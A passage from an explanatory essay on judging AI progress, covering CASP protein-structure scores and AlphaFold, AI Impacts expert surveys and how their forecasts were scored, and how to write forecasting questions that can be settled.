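| A | 50 | 70 | 88 | 96 | 76 |
| B | 75 | 91 | 96 | 98 | 90 |
| C | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

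B is slightly off in many places, while C is almost perfect for 90 amino acids and badly wrong for the other ten. They get the same score, but C is useless for designing a drug that would attach to those ten amino acids.

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Columbia University researcher who builds prediction programs, gave a rough guide to the scale in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, a post written days after the 2020 results. Random guesses score about 20. A program that gets the overall arrangement of the chain roughly right scores about 50, and one that gets it accurately scores about 70. Scores exceed 90 only when the fine details are also right. CASP's assessors had long treated 90 as equivalent to experimental accuracy by convention, but AlQuraishi put the mark at 95.

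### What AlphaFold scored and what people had expected

Hill and Stein report that winning scores rarely exceeded 40 up to 2016. The first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020.

Accounts of AlphaFold 2's 2020 score differ because they use different measures. Its median across all targets was 92.4, and its average was a little lower because a few bad predictions pulled it down. In the hardest category, which contained proteins with few known relatives, it scored 87. Hill and Stein describe the earlier scores of 40 and 60 as averages over all targets, but those scores probably come from the hardest category too, because older programs did much better when they could copy a similar structure. If so, the comparable scores rose from 40 to 60 to 87, which is still a very large gain.

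AlphaFold 2 made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, while its predecessor had done so for about a third. AlphaFold 2's typical error in placing the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the runner-up. The organisers found that the 2020 targets were harder than those of the previous few rounds, so easier targets can't explain the result.

After the 2018 round, AlQuraishi published a forecast that the median score would reach between 70 and 90 in 2022. He also thought that scores above 90 for most proteins would not come until the late 2020s, but he didn't publish that part then. By his estimate, AlphaFold 2 arrived seven to nine years early. The runner-up's accuracy in 2020 was about what he had predicted for 2022, so his forecast would have looked reasonable if DeepMind had not entered.

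The forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events, are less informative. One question asked whether a protein breakthrough, with the threshold set at a score of 90, would happen before 2031. Metaculus' *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?*, written before the 2022 round, found forecasters almost certain that it would. The essay concluded that this advance had not surprised them, though others had. But it acknowledged that AlphaFold's progress before Metaculus asked the question had left little room for surprise.

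The essay gave 87 as AlphaFold 2's final score and treated 90 as not yet reached, but AlphaFold 2's median score across all targets had already passed 90. A milestone based on this score therefore has to specify which proteins count and whether to use the median or the average.

### Familiar parts and new ones

AlphaFold 2 is a neural network with 93 million parameters. DeepMind trained it by a standard method on about 170,000 measured structures. It also used an existing way of getting clues about a protein's structure from evolution. If two amino acids are far apart in the chain, but species in which one has changed usually have a change in the other too, the two probably touch in the folded protein, where a change in one would spoil the fit unless the other changed to match.

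Other parts also had precedents. AlQuraishi and another group had each built a network, trainable as a single system, that predicted the finished shape from the sequence. Researchers had also designed networks that give consistent answers regardless of a molecule's orientation.

AlphaFold 2's biggest novelty was how it used the evolutionary clues. Earlier programs reduced the related sequences to statistics about pairs of amino acids and used these to predict the distances between them. A separate procedure then looked for a shape that fitted the distances. AlphaFold 2 keeps the sequences themselves. It uses its current estimate of the structure to determine which parts of them to focus on, revises the estimate, and repeats this many times. Further layers turn the result into positions in space. Because DeepMind trained all of these steps together, it could use errors in the final shape to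 improve every part of the network.

Tests on OpenFold, an open-source near-copy of AlphaFold 2, suggest that the design mattered more than the quantity of data. Nielsen reports that when OpenFold's developers trained it on only 1,000 randomly chosen structures, it did slightly better than the first AlphaFold. With 10,000, it roughly matched the version trained on everything. When they removed 95% of the broad types of fold from the training data, OpenFold still did about as well as the first AlphaFold, which is hard to explain if the network mostly memorises shapes.

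### Whether the problem was "solved"

John Moult, CASP's founder, said in 2020 that "in some sense" the problem was solved. AlQuraishi agreed, but thought that it depended on how one defined a solution and that thoughtful people could disagree. His reasoning was that AlphaFold 2 had turned most of what was left in structure prediction from a scientific problem into an engineering one. Experts know which pieces they need to solve an engineering problem, even if assembling them takes huge effort, whereas nobody knows how to get to the answer to a scientific problem, and finding out might take a year or a century.

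AlQuraishi estimated that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shape of an ordinary single chain to within 3 or 4 ångströms more than 90% of the time, if it had related sequences to work from. The term "protein folding" often covers more than that. Many proteins work in complexes of several chains, but AlphaFold 2 predicted each chain alone. Many also switch between shapes. Some stretches of protein are disordered, meaning that they have no stable shape, so a single predicted structure can't be right for them. The predicted shape also doesn't explain how the chain folds into it. AlQuraishi considered this folding process an open scientific problem that might take 5 to 100 years to solve.

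The claim that the rest was engineering could be tested. AlQuraishi predicted that moving from single proteins to complexes would be easier than solving single proteins had been. CASP's 2022 round supported him, as the accuracy of predicted complexes rose enormously once teams applied deep learning. Later results have been less favorable to his prediction.

### The 2024 and 2026 rounds

*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) is the CASP organisers' account of the 2024 round. Scores for single proteins had barely moved since 2022, even though DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3. The organisers think that most predictions already agree with the measurements as closely as experimental error allows, so this part of the test is saturated.

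Other tasks still had plenty of room for improvement. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reported moderate gains in predicting complexes but still described the task as an unsolved challenge.

| Task in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | Close to the experimental limit for most targets |
| Protein complexes | Leading teams predicted slightly more than half to high accuracy |
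| Drug-like molecules attached to proteins | AlphaFold 3 placed about half accurately enough to be useful to chemists |
| Molecules with several distinct shapes | Teams accurately predicted a previously unknown shape for one target in ten |
| RNA, a relative of DNA that also folds | Poor unless a similar structure was known |

Deep learning predicted RNA structures no better than older methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think this is probably mainly because laboratories have measured far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, which leaves too little data to train on. If so, AlQuraishi was right that the remaining work isn't mainly conceptual. Collecting the data could still take a very long time.

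The organisers then made the test harder. For 2026, CASP told laboratories that a protein AlphaFold 3 can model well is probably not challenging enough. Harder targets make the test more useful to researchers, but the scores can no longer be compared directly with those from earlier years. If the average stays flat while the targets get harder, the programs have improved.

Teams discussed the 2026 results at a conference in Rome that began on 30 November. Mao and Yang (2026) reported in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had come first in several categories. These included single proteins and immune complexes, such as antibodies attached to their targets. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and picks the most promising result. The report is based on information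 from the supercomputer centre. Immune complexes were a notable weakness in 2024, and because the report gives rankings without scores, it doesn't show whether any team now predicts them well.

AlphaFold 2 was a specialised program, but general-purpose AI systems can now attempt the same task. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) found that leading coding agents predict structures reasonably well when they can use databases of known sequences and structures, but much less accurately without them. The agents were also barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts, something AlphaFold 2 does well.

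### What a blind test can and can't fix

CASP's entrants can't pick their most flattering examples or mark their own work, as a company writing a press release can. They also can't adjust a program until it reproduces the right answer, because they don't have the answer. A blind test can also provide much more evidence than a match with a champion, such as Deep Blue's six games against Kasparov. AlphaFold 2 did best on 88 of 97 proteins against more than a hundred rival groups, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The scores also show how far ahead it was.

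The official answers can still be wrong, even when they are kept secret. Only five of AlphaFold 2's 93 predictions scored below 70. Two of those five were for proteins that laboratories had measured by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which infers a structure from the signals of atoms in a magnetic field. Nielsen describes a 2022 study of 904 human proteins that found AlphaFold's predictions were usually more accurate than the NMR structures, so CASP may have marked some good predictions as poor.

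The test can also cover only what laboratories can measure. Many of the structures come from crystals, as does much of AlphaFold's training data. AlQuraishi pointed out that a protein in a living cell isn't in a crystal. If crystals distort some shapes, a program could learn the distortion and be scored as correct for reproducing it.

CASP's results don't separate the effect of good ideas from that of large resources either. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 128 of Google's AI chips for several weeks, then used between 5 and 40 graphics processors for hours or days on each protein. University teams could rarely afford that. At the 2020 conference, DeepMind gave so little detail about its method that AlQuraishi complained publicly. Outsiders had to wait until July 2021 for the code, and until then they could be confident that the program worked but couldn't explain why.

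CASP's organisers can have ties to entrants even though the test is blind. DeepMind's John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, is on CASP's scientific advisory board. According to boboviz (2025), a forum user, the news site STAT reported in July 2025 that DeepMind would make a one-time gift to keep CASP going for about a year. A sponsor can't see the answers, but it could in principle influence which problems the test includes. There is no sign of this in the 2026 categories, which the organisers chose largely because they are hard for AlphaFold.

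### What changed in research

Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors in 2020, said that AlphaFold 2 would "change everything". A CASP score can't show whether it did, but economists have since studied how biologists' work has changed. DeepMind released 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later. If predictions could replace experiments, laboratories should have started doing fewer experiments.

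Hill and Stein found that laboratories kept measuring protein structures at almost the same rate after AlphaFold, and increasingly used its predictions as a starting point for interpreting their data. Basic research on proteins that had no measured structure before AlphaFold rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that had one. Hill and Stein found no similar rise in early-stage drug research, but the estimates are noisy and companies keep much of that work private.

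Mohnen and Gans compared proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold 2 predicts with high confidence. They estimate that for proteins it predicts confidently in full, AlphaFold 2 led laboratories to publish 41% more structures, and 64% more follow-up structures of proteins already measured. Laboratories didn't publish more first structures of previously unmeasured proteins, and structures with new kinds of fold became less common.

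The 41% rise and Hill and Stein's almost unchanged total can both be right. Mohnen and Gans estimate a difference between well-predicted and poorly predicted proteins, which laboratories could create by switching from poorly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones without doing more experiments overall. The findings about unfamiliar proteins are also compatible if biologists are using the predicted shapes to study what these proteins do, instead of measuring the shapes.

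Mohnen and Gans worry about the missing folds because later systems will train on today's measurements. More experiments on familiar proteins would do little to help AI predict unfamiliar ones, and CASP's RNA results suggest that predictions can be much worse when measurements are scarce.

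## Expert surveys that list tasks and ask for dates

AlQuraishi's forecast for protein structures was one specialist's view of his own field. Finding out whether AI researchers in general expected a result requires asking many of them beforehand. AI Impacts has done this four times since 2016, with nearly the same list of tasks each time. The surveys are best known for their forecasts of when machines will outperform people at everything, which nobody can check yet. Their forecasts for individual tasks are more useful here because enough time has passed to check some of them.

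### The 2016 survey

The first survey went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. It included 32 "narrow tasks". In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years format, other respondents estimated the chance that the task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

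As in the StarCraft question, "feasible" meant that a well-resourced lab could achieve the task within a year. AI Impacts told respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to try, so their forecasts didn't depend on guesses about which projects companies would find worthwhile.

AI Impacts worded some tasks much more precisely than others:

| Wording in the 2016 list | Median years to a 10%, 50% and 90% chance |
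|---|---|
| "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker" | 1, 3, 5.5 |
| "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" | 2, 5.5, 10 |
| "Beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets", with a two-legged robot | 5, 10, 20 |
| "Compose a song that is good enough to reach the US Top 40" | 5, 10, 20 |
| Give "good answers in natural language" to factual questions that have no definite correct answer | 4, 10, 17.5 |

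Anyone with a stopwatch could judge the race. The laundry task has a standard of comparison, but someone would still have to time some shop assistants to apply it. The song only has to be "good enough" for the charts, and many songs that are good enough never chart. The last task doesn't specify who decides whether an answer is good.

A precisely worded milestone can still be a poor measure of capability. Poker tournaments, for example, depend so much on luck that a mediocre program might win one and an excellent program might enter for years without winning.

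### How the forecasts did

In February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, the researcher at Rethink Priorities who ruled on the StarCraft milestone compared all 32 forecasts with what had happened. A task is feasible if a lab could finish it within a year, so he assumed that anything AI had done by then had been feasible a year earlier, and he looked up the probabilities for 5.5 years after the survey. He used only the fixed-probabilities answers, because even the shortest period in the other format had not ended.

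He judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, with a 90% confidence range of 7 to 15. He estimated that the experts had expected about nine.

| Chance implied by the experts' median dates | Tasks | Ruled met |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. To see whether the experts' dates had been too early or too late, the researcher multiplied the predicted times by 1.5, which worsened the score to 0.26, and then divided them by 1.5, which worsened it to 0.29. He concluded that the experts had done fairly well.

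The experts got the overall pace about right, but their score is little reason to think that they knew which tasks would come first. Someone who knew only that about nine of the 32 tasks were due, and gave each of the 32 a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. The researcher generally rounded the experts' probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%, which was a little unfair to them, but linear interpolation between the dates they gave also produces a score of 0.22.

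In a different comparison, he assigned the experts' dates to the tasks at random and got a much worse score of 0.31. That score came from a single random draw, and with the same rulings the average over all possible draws is about 0.27. Even comparing the experts with this average makes them look better than they should, because shuffling attaches confident forecasts to tasks that nobody was confident about.

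Errors in opposite directions seem to have cancelled out. AI progressed faster than the experts expected at language and programming, and more slowly at games and robotics. Of the six tasks that AI achieved when given less than even odds, five involved speech, text or code. The four it missed despite at least even odds were three video-game tasks and one laundry task.

### Disputed rulings

Other people who read the scoring disagreed with several rulings. Apart from StarCraft, most of the arguments were about language and programming.

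One task was to learn to sort lists of numbers far longer than any in the training data, "without being given the form of the solution". The researcher counted it as met because a sorting program with a learned component had handled up to a billion numbers and run 3.38 times as fast as a standard method. A colleague from AI Impacts objected that the task asked for a particular kind of neural network, then deferred to him. The colleague's objection looks stronger. People designed the program's sorting procedure, and the learned part only estimates where each number belongs. AI Impacts wanted to know whether a network could discover a general method for itself, and the program's speed is not evidence that one can.

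A related task was to write readable Python code for sorting when "given only" a definition of a sorted list and some examples of sorting in progress. OpenAI's Codex could write such code, but its training data included many public copies of the same algorithm. The researcher decided that "given" covered only what the system receives when asked for the code, and ruled the task met. If the word also covers training, the task was still open. A task description that limits what a system may know has to specify whether the limit applies during training, during use or both.

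The transcription dispute arose because one reader misremembered the standard. That reader was going to mark the task as failed because AI was still worse than the best human transcribers, but the wording requires only the level of "a typical human", in a noisy environment and with a variety of accents. Another reader tried OpenAI's Whisper and found that it correctly transcribed "Hyderabad" in a recording where YouTube's captions had "hyper bus and". On a noisy recording with varied accents, however, Whisper seemed to do worse than a typical person. The researcher still counted the task as met, citing OpenAI's finding that Whisper came close to professional transcribers. A typical person is an easier standard than a professional, but the comparison with people is hardest to guess for speech in a noisy room.

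For translation, AI had to match someone fluent in both languages but unskilled at translating, "for most types of text, and for most popular languages". One reader tried ChatGPT and thought it had succeeded. The researcher asked three bilingual friends, who all thought they were better than AI, and ruled that it had failed. A third person found that AI usually beat him between English and Italian but struggled with idioms. The wording is reasonably good, and a blind comparison across a dozen languages could have settled whether AI met the standard, but nobody involved had one, so they relied on friends and quick tests.

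The last of these was a high-school history essay that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. The researcher found no public example of success, and a teacher had marked two ChatGPT essays at 9 out of 20 or lower. Soon afterwards, the researcher and a reader who had challenged him agreed that Microsoft's new Bing chatbot was good enough, but he kept his ruling because the chatbot had come out after his deadline. OpenAI had obviously built the model behind the chatbot earlier. A milestone needs to specify whether it counts from when a system exists or from when the public can see it.

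One task was too easy to meet as worded. It required AI to explain a game-playing program's moves in a way that "feels concise and complete to a layman", but an invented explanation can feel complete without being true. The researcher at first ruled that AI had failed, then changed his mind after ChatGPT explained its moves in Scrabble and described what it *imagined* another program was doing in an Atari game.

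How much a dispute affects the score depends on the forecast. A 50% forecast has a squared gap of 0.25 whether the task succeeds or fails, so the long argument over StarCraft made no difference to the score. For a task forecast at 10%, changing the ruling from failure to success raises the squared gap from 0.01 to 0.81, which adds 0.025 to the average over 32 tasks. The changed ruling on explaining games therefore accounts for the whole rise in the experts' score from 0.19, as first published, to 0.21. Two other sets of rulings are also defensible. If the Python, transcription and game-explanation tasks had all been ruled failures, the score would be 0.14. If those three had remained successes and the translation and essay tasks had been ruled successes too, it would be 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to everything.

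### Why nobody can observe feasibility

As with StarCraft, when no AI has done a task, the public record often doesn't show whether AI isn't good enough or nobody has seriously tried.

Angry Birds is the clearest case. Players fire birds from a catapult at towers of blocks, and the experts gave AI a 90% chance of being able to beat the best humans on new levels within six years. AI still couldn't do this by 2023. The game's simple controls and obvious measure of success should suit a learning system well, so the likeliest explanation is that no major lab cared about it. The researcher roughly guessed that if the top labs had spent the previous year on four of the neglected tasks (Angry Birds, Atari, laundry and playing Go after little practice), there was a 40 to 50% chance that they would have managed two of them.

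Counting only public achievements makes AI look less capable than it was. More than ten of the tasks were probably feasible in early 2022, in which case the experts' total of nine was somewhat too low.

This also makes it harder to test whether progress is stalling by looking for overdue milestones, because a missed Angry Birds milestone is almost no evidence of anything. An unmet forecast from these surveys counts against growth only if someone with enough resources tried the task and failed.

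### Two ways of asking the same question

Respondents to the 2016 survey gave different answers depending on the question format, though the two formats should produce matching answers. If a researcher answers "in ten years" when asked when a task will have a 50% chance of being feasible, they should answer "50%" when asked how likely it is to be feasible within ten years.

| Question | Fixed probabilities: years to a 50% chance | Fixed years: chance within that time |
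|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | 40 years | 30% |
| A US Top 40 song | 10 years | 27.5% |

People asked about a fixed number of years usually gave later forecasts. When the Rethink Priorities researcher checked ten of the narrow tasks, the fixed-years format gave later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier ones for two. His score of 0.21 covers only one of the formats, so it doesn't show how well the experts would have done if AI Impacts had asked everyone in the other format.

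The gap is bigger when the wording changes as well. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Respondents asked when every *occupation* would be fully automatable gave the same chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, and both questions were about what would be possible rather than what employers would do, so it is hard to see why the second would take 69 years longer. Many respondents had probably not worked out a view of either date before they were asked.

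AI Impacts keeps both formats because of these differences. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, explains in *FAQ* (2025), her account of the methods, that each respondent is randomly assigned one format and keeps it throughout. This lets AI Impacts measure the effect of the format, but not determine which answer is closer to what people believe.

The usual way to turn the answers into a single forecast is to fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three points and combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgement calls. For example, if three researchers put the chance of AI doing a task by 2030 at 5%, 10% and 80%, the median is 10% and the average is about 32%, and a newspaper could report either as what experts think.

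### Did researchers change their minds?

AI Impacts invites authors from recent conferences to each survey, so its results can change because researchers change their minds or because different people answer. Surveying the same people again is the best way to separate these causes. A separate survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues in late 2019 partly did this by including people who had answered in 2016.

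The 738 respondents to AI Impacts' second survey, in 2022, collectively gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at everything by 2060. A reader of the Rethink Priorities scoring, who had been working on a similar analysis, called the new forecasts for individual tasks "total garbage". Respondents had predicted that AI would take about five years to do several tasks that ChatGPT could do a few months later, and at least one that AI had clearly done already. He argued that the 2016 group must have been lucky, since its good score depended partly on ChatGPT, which the 2022 group failed to predict even though its release was much closer.

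The waiting times had shortened since 2016, mostly because time had passed. Six years of progress in language models had hardly changed the forecast dates. The median wait for a Top 40 song fell from ten years to about five, which moved the date from 2026 to 2027. For answering open-ended questions, the wait fell from ten years to about three, which moved the date from 2026 to 2025.

Respondents who put a finished task in the future may have read the wording more strictly than the people scoring it, or not known about work outside their specialism. The phrase "how many years until" also suggests that the answer isn't zero. Even so, if a researcher is several years off about what AI can already do, their forecasts for the next decade are doubtful. The criticism seems to me mostly right about the language forecasts, where the 2016 group's dates were also too late, and less damaging to the forecasts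 of overall pace.

The third survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), took place in October 2023, after ChatGPT's release. The 2,778 researchers who took part gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2022 group's date. They also gave several tasks at least an even chance of being feasible by 2028, including building a payment processing site and fine-tuning a language model. AI Impacts had widened its invitations from two publication venues to six, but ChatGPT probably explains more of a 13-year shift in little more than a year than the wider invitations do.

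### The December 2024 survey

AI Impacts questioned more than 1,000 researchers for its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It again invited people who had published at top conferences, and Grace describes all four surveys as very similar in design. One question was when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems with a million-dollar prize each. The median estimate was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

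Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem in the month the survey came out, although formal validation could take several years. If the solution is correct, the task was feasible under the survey's definition by about September 2025, less than a year after the researchers answered.

A 50% date of 2054 still allows for an earlier solution. If someone thought the chance was the same every year, that date would imply a chance of about 2% by September 2025. The 10% dates are a better guide to how surprised people should be by an early success. In 2016, for example, researchers were asked about a harder task, routinely producing and proving new theorems at the standard of top journals. The median 50% date was 2066, but the 10% date was 2026, so the 50% date alone would not have shown how uncertain they were.

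Despite the delay in publication, the survey still records what researchers expected before the event. But the delay made it much less useful as a warning, because for 21 months anyone planning around expert opinion had to rely on the 2023 results.

### What a median can show

The most common complaint about these surveys is that only people worried about AI answer them. Grace reports a response rate of 15% in 2023, compared with 4% for a similar survey by another group. AI Impacts paid respondents and kept the topic vague in the invitation, and Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This can't rule out that respondents held unusual opinions. But it makes the surveys considerably better evidence of what researchers thought than the few quotations in a news story that were available for Go.

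Researchers' expectations can differ from what was likely. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI but have no special skill at forecasting. The 2016 results are consistent with this, since respondents estimated the total well but showed little sign of knowing which tasks would come first. I would therefore trust a survey's forecast for a long list of tasks much more than its forecast for any single task.

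A median also does not show how much experts disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes a 2025 expert panel in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 and another quarter gave it 30%. A solution in 2026 would surprise the first group much less than the second.

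The surveys also don't give enough information to calculate the likelihood ratio, because each respondent gives only one probability per task. That probability combines the chance of success if capabilities keep growing with the chance if they stall. Suppose a researcher considers growth and stalling equally likely and gives a task a 2% chance overall. That could mean 3% under growth and 1% under stalling, for a ratio of 3. It could also mean 3.9% and 0.1%, for a ratio of 39, or 2% under both, in which case success would not be evidence of growth. A high ratio is more plausible for a famous mathematical problem, because few people would expect systems that had stopped improving to solve one. AI Impacts could estimate the ratio by asking respondents for both probabilities.

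## Writing forecasting questions that can be settled

People argued over many of the 2016 survey's forecasts because nobody had agreed beforehand how to judge them. Forecasting platforms, websites that collect probabilities from the public and later score them, try to write the rules for judging each question before it opens. The question then stays open for months or years while forecasters update their estimates.

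A question needs criteria for what has to happen, a source that will show whether it did, and a deadline. "AI is getting better at understanding speech" has none of these. One could instead ask whether, by the end of next year, a reputable journal will publish an article finding that commercially available software makes fewer transcription errors than people do. The answer can also be a date or a number, such as the best system's error rate on a certain day.

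Metaculus launched its first series of AI questions in January 2017 and introduced 16 of them in *When will AI arrive?*. The subjects included poker, Angry Birds, StarCraft II, World Cup football, driverless lorries and speech transcription. One question was about when a machine would beat three capable people at a very general exam. Metaculus planned to give more weight to forecasters with good track records. It could measure those records only by settling well-defined questions.

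Some early questions depended on details that had little to do with AI. A question about poker with three or more players had a short deadline and resolved "no" two years before a program succeeded. Metaculus didn't ask again in time to record what people expected. Questions about Winograd schemas relied on a competition, but its organisers cancelled both that competition and the next one.

### Six ways for a question to fail

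In 2019 Jacob Lagerros, who posted as Terraform, and Ben Goldhaber described six common faults in AI forecasting questions, including many of their own.

| Fault | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | A program plays a game with no "hardcoded knowledge" | People understand the term differently |
| Underspecification | A journal article finds that software transcribes speech better than people | The article might find it better in business meetings and worse elsewhere |
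| Spurious resolution | A government nationalises an AI lab | The US could take over General Motors to rescue its car business, and GM has a self-driving car division |
| Trivial pathway | A program becomes superhuman at Angry Birds | The answer depends mostly on whether anyone bothers to build one |
| Badly chosen numbers | Machines can do 100% of jobs | A few odd jobs could delay this long after machines can do 99.999% |
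| Bad incentives | The world ends in 2024 | Nobody would be around to collect points for predicting it |

It is still easy to write a question that looks precise but is underspecified. Suppose a question had asked whether any model would score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored well below that with ARC Prize's standard setup, but Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a launch-day score above 90%. Because the question didn't specify a setup, both yes and no would have been defensible answers.

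Trivial pathways matter most for judging whether AI is still improving. Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, wanted indicators that almost always occur when the important event does and almost never otherwise. A question falls short of this standard if its milestone can be reached only when a lab chooses to pursue it.

Suppose that a lab trying a task succeeds 95% of the time if AI has the underlying ability and 5% of the time if it doesn't. If some lab is certain to try, success is evidence for the ability with a likelihood ratio of 19, and failure is equally strong evidence against it. Someone who started at even odds would move to 95% after a success or 5% after a failure.

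Now suppose there is only a 30% chance that anyone tries, whether or not AI has the ability. A "yes" is as informative as before, because its ratio is still 0.285/0.015 = 19. But a "no" is now weak evidence. Its ratio is 0.715/0.985, or about 0.73, which lowers belief only from 50% to 42%.

### A dictionary, a council and a database

Terraform and Goldhaber's *AI Forecasting Infrastructure* introduced three tools that any forecasting project could use. Writing a single good question could take many hours, and the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, had answered about 500 questions in four years. Lagerros and Goldhaber roughly estimated that forecasting AI properly might require between 1,400 and 42,000, so they wanted people to reuse one another's work.

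The first tool was Parallel's *AI Forecasting Dictionary* (2019). It counts a job as "automatable" if a machine can do it better than an employee of middling skill, even at 10,000 times the cost, with "6 months of training or less". In 2019 this covered lift operators but not ambulance drivers. Question writers cite a version number so that later edits to the dictionary don't change the meaning of old questions.

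Even this entry is ambiguous, because the six months of training could apply to the employee or the machine. The hardest terms to define were also the most important. One was "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, which loosely means AI as broadly capable as a person. Parallel's *Open Problems* suggests that writers could number the competing definitions, choose one, or drop the word. The dictionary's latest release is version 0.3.0, from 2019, which suggests that it never became a common standard.

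The second tool was the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of volunteers with technical expertise who would rule on cases that the public record couldn't settle. Suppose someone had predicted in 2000 that by 2020 a program could reach superhuman strength at the board game Othello by playing itself. AlphaZero's method could very plausibly do this, but a strict judge would mark the forecast wrong if nobody had built the program. The council could instead decide whether a lab would have succeeded if it had tried. It could also judge whether a result on a new benchmark matched one on an old benchmark that researchers had abandoned.

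The last tool was a free database of 76 AI questions, each with detailed resolution criteria and a robustness rating, which measures how well the question avoids the six faults.

### One question taken apart

One of these questions was whether a neural model would score 70% or more on a high school mathematics exam by 2021. Exams differ greatly in difficulty, and the wording doesn't specify which one to use, whether the model may use a calculator, or whether it has to read diagrams. Researchers might also move on to a different test, or a model might be able to score 70% without anyone giving it the exam.

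The database rates the question's robustness as high because its full criteria allow three routes to "yes":

1. A credible report shows a neural model scoring at least 70% on the set of tasks in a particular 2019 DeepMind paper.
2. A council of experts judges it 95% likely that a sufficiently competent lab could build such a model if it tried.
3. A neural model does something on another benchmark that the council judges equally impressive, with 95% confidence.

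Naming the set of tasks fixes the difficulty, and the third route allows for researchers switching to other benchmarks. The clause "95% likely such a model could be implemented" means forecasters don't have to guess whether a lab will care about school mathematics.

The clause turns a question about what AI can do into one about when experts will be nearly certain of it, which may be much later. Suppose the council considers ten such questions and each time puts the chance that a lab could have succeeded at 80%. If those odds are right, about eight of the achievements were feasible, but the clause won't resolve any of the questions "yes". Nobody can check the council's judgement either, unless a lab later runs the experiment.

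A lower threshold, such as 50%, would reduce the delay but let through more mistakes. Another option is to resolve the question to a probability, as in the prediction market *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* If no adequate test took place, the market would resolve to its creator's estimate of the probability that an engineer could have got an existing AI to out-forecast the community within four months, so an estimate of 80% would resolve the market at 80%. The creator promised not to trade in the market.

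A model can still do well on the benchmark without being good at mathematics. Lagerros and Goldhaber acknowledged that picking the top scorer favors systems fitted to the test, and they had no good general remedy.

### Choosing something worth asking about

A question can avoid all six faults and still be about something unimportant. Newman's four criteria for a milestone (Second Thoughts, 2023) cover both problems. He tested about ten milestones and concluded that only two seemed to meet all four criteria: excelling at the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students, and having a robot do the laundry in a random house.

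| Newman's criterion | The Putnam | Laundry in a random house |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and easy to judge | Yes, the competition has official marks | Mostly, but someone has to decide how many houses and how many failures |
| Indicates real economic impact | Only indirectly, since nobody pays for contest answers | Yes, it is work that people pay for |
| Measures the thing of interest directly | No, if the interest is in new mathematics | Yes |
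| Can't be reached by a trick | Mostly, because the problems are new each year | Mostly, because the developers haven't seen the house |

Newman seems too generous about the Putnam. He introduced it as an easier step towards new theorems, which makes it the kind of proxy he criticised in chess and the bar exam. Laundry is a better milestone, although the rules would need more detail before anyone staked money on them. AI Impacts' version compares a robot's folding with a shop assistant's, which is easier to measure but doesn't test whether the robot can find the washing machine.

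His milestone for new theorems is more relevant than the Putnam but harder to judge. The result has to be good enough for a competitive journal even if a human had produced it. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, predicted in January 2026 that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. She writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that she later decided this prediction was clearly wrong, then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed.

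Many real-world milestones have the flaw that Newman found in counting open software requests, because AI changes the mix of work that people still need done. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy in 2023, proposes taking all the work people did in 2023 and measuring how many fewer human hours the same output would need in a later year. This avoids the flaw because AI can't change that set of work by doing some of it. However, settling each question might take a small research project.

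### Were Metaculus's forecasters surprised?

The 2022 Metaculus essay on AI milestones that found forecasters weren't surprised by AlphaFold was an essay contest entry, not the platform's own review. It also covered eight other fields. The essayist counted forecasters as surprised about StarCraft and programming, partly surprised about image generation, and not surprised about poker or Winograd schemas. The essayist thought it was too early to tell for Montezuma's Revenge, robotics and school tests.

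StarCraft was the clearest surprise. When AlphaStar's victory over professionals became public in January 2019, forecasters thought such a win was still six months away, and before the event began they had expected it to take 18 months. The evidence on images was much weaker because it came from a question about whether a particular Japanese comics magazine would publish work credited to an AI, which depends on the magazine's editors as well as the technology. The essayist also hadn't defined "surprise" in advance and counted any forecast date that moved closer as one.

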